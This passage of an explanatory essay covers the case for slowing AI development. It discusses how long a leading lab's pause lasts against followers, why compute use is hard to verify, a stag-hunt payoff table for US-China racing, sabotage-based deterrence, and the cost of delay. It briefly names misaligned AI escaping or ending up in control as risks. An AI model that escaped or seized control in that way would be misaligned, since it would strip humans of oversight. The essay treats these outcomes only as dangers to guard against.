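Chan and colleagues recognise that a government could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours. They present their proposals only as options for policymakers, and they leave open what measurement should trigger a pause, the question companies and governments would probably argue about most.

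### How much time can one developer gain?

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use that lead to spend more time on safety. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on restraint in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead." The developer doesn't need anyone's agreement to do this, but it can continue only until its rivals catch up.

On 3 December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If the leader stopped for a year and the follower kept up its pace, the follower would catch up in about three months and end the year about nine months ahead.

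That comparison probably makes the lead look shorter than it is, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Followers may also learn from the leader's products, so they might slow down if the leader stopped releasing any. The gap also depends on the skill. In October, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

A small company that downloaded a model as good as OpenAI's would not have the computers to run millions of copies, so it could not build an equally large research workforce. Restraining the few companies with the most computing power could therefore slow an intelligence explosion by much more than three months, as long as the restraints applied to all of them.

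Over time, smaller developers can make up for a lack of computers with better algorithms. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reach the leader's present level in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would be working on them with fewer computers, but automated research could speed this up.

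A rival's promise to hold back is hard to check without access to its computers. Making better chips requires factories that take years to build and that satellites can photograph, but a company can immediately use better software in the research that produced it, on computers it already has. If it moved half of those computers from serving customers to automated research, the building would look the same from outside and might use the same amount of electricity.

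### Would rival states restrain each other?

People often describe the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by catching a stag together, but each will settle for chasing a hare alone if he expects the others to leave.

Carlsmith gives an example with invented risks. If your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. To see what follows, suppose your government values a world that it leads at 100, a shared world at 70, a world that its rival leads at 40, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to win. Your government's expected results are then:

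| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 63 | 16 |
| You rush | 50 | 33 |

A government does best by copying its rival. If it expects the rival to hold back, it should hold back too, because 63 is more than 50. If it expects the rival to rush, it should rush, which can lead a rival that would have held back to rush as well.

The result depends on how dangerous the government thinks its own AI would be. If it put the risk of building superintelligence first at 30% instead of 50%, rushing against a cautious rival would be worth 70, and it would rush whatever the rival did. With these values, that holds for any risk below 37%. So two governments with the same ambitions could behave differently because one took the danger more seriously. Frightening evidence could turn an arms race into a stag hunt, but only if both governments found it convincing.

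*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, relies on threats more than trust to restrain states. A state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It might begin with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Since every state would know this, none would dare to bid for dominance. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

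Carlsmith sees an advantage in such deterrence, because it could arise out of existing rivalries without a treaty. But it seems dangerously unstable to him, partly because it works only while countries can't defend their projects against sabotage. Chan and colleagues list among the dangers of an intelligence explosion that a state might attack pre-emptively because it fears a rival's lead. They want states to make clear in advance whether and how they would deter each other.

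The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. A country that sabotages a rival's AI has to act before the AI is too strong, when the evidence may be a few stolen documents about its software. The sabotage might come too late if spies took three months to confirm that an intelligence explosion had begun, but if they mistook an ordinary training run for one, their government might start a war over it.

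Even successful deterrence would not address some risks. A state has a reason to attack a rival that is about to win, but much less reason to attack a careless rival that is far behind, even though that rival's AI might also escape.

### How much restraint is worth its cost?

Carlsmith argues that if there are realistic situations in which humanity survives only by deliberately slowing AI development, then refusing ever to slow down means accepting extinction in those situations. Carlsmith therefore wants people to start building the ability to slow down, even if they never need to use it.

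Delay could also do harm. If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, people would die each year while they waited for it. Carlsmith puts the present death rate at about 0.75% a year, and guesses that the risk of other catastrophes that would end civilisation is about 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence removed both, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight we give future generations. Safety researchers could probably manage that for the first few years. After that they might have used up the easy improvements, and waiting would become harder to justify.

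A high risk alone doesn't justify a long pause. If the risk were 30% and research weren't lowering it, waiting would only add other dangers. A low risk might justify a short pause if a year's work could remove most of it. Carlsmith criticises people who want to delay AI until there is something close to proof that it's safe, because the world wouldn't be safe in the meantime.

Carlsmith thinks regulation within one country could work roughly as it does for aircraft. A company would have to convince a neutral regulator that its next model was safe before developing it, which is far more than any AI company has to do now. The regulator wouldn't build any AI, and several companies could go on competing and keep their secrets from each other.

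Regulation would be much harder between rival countries, because neither would trust the regulator. To show that its next model was safe, the United States might have to reveal its best algorithms to an organisation with Chinese staff, and China would have the same worry about American staff. A complete halt would avoid this problem, since nobody would have to judge whether a new model was safe, but it would also delay the safety research it was meant to allow.

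Carlsmith guesses that a large group of countries could prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so governments know where to look. Preventing it for decades would be much harder, because better algorithms would let people do more with hidden computers. To find every secret project, governments might need surveillance that would be frightening in itself. Carlsmith also worries that restraint could concentrate AI in one project or one dominant country, or let an authoritarian state take the lead.

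Such dangers are central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They oppose drastic measures, especially "nonproliferation", which means allowing only a few trusted organisations to build or hold powerful AI. They doubt it would last, because knowledge spreads and the cost of building a given model keeps falling. It would also need extraordinary international cooperation and could give people a false sense of security.

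Above all, Narayanan and Kapoor think it would make society more fragile. If everyone depended on a few AI companies, one flaw could affect thousands of products, and those companies would have great power over everyone else. They would rather make society resilient to harm from any source. They favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences, which would be useful even if they were wrong about how fast AI develops.

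Their objection applies more to some kinds of restraint than to others. Limiting AI to two licensed companies would concentrate power, but requiring every company to wait a month before training a successor would not, at least if the government enforced the rule evenly. Most of the proposals for visibility would also fit their approach. The main disagreement is about mistakes people can't recover from. Resilience lets people learn from a failure and do better next time, so it helps much less if the first serious failure leaves an AI in control.
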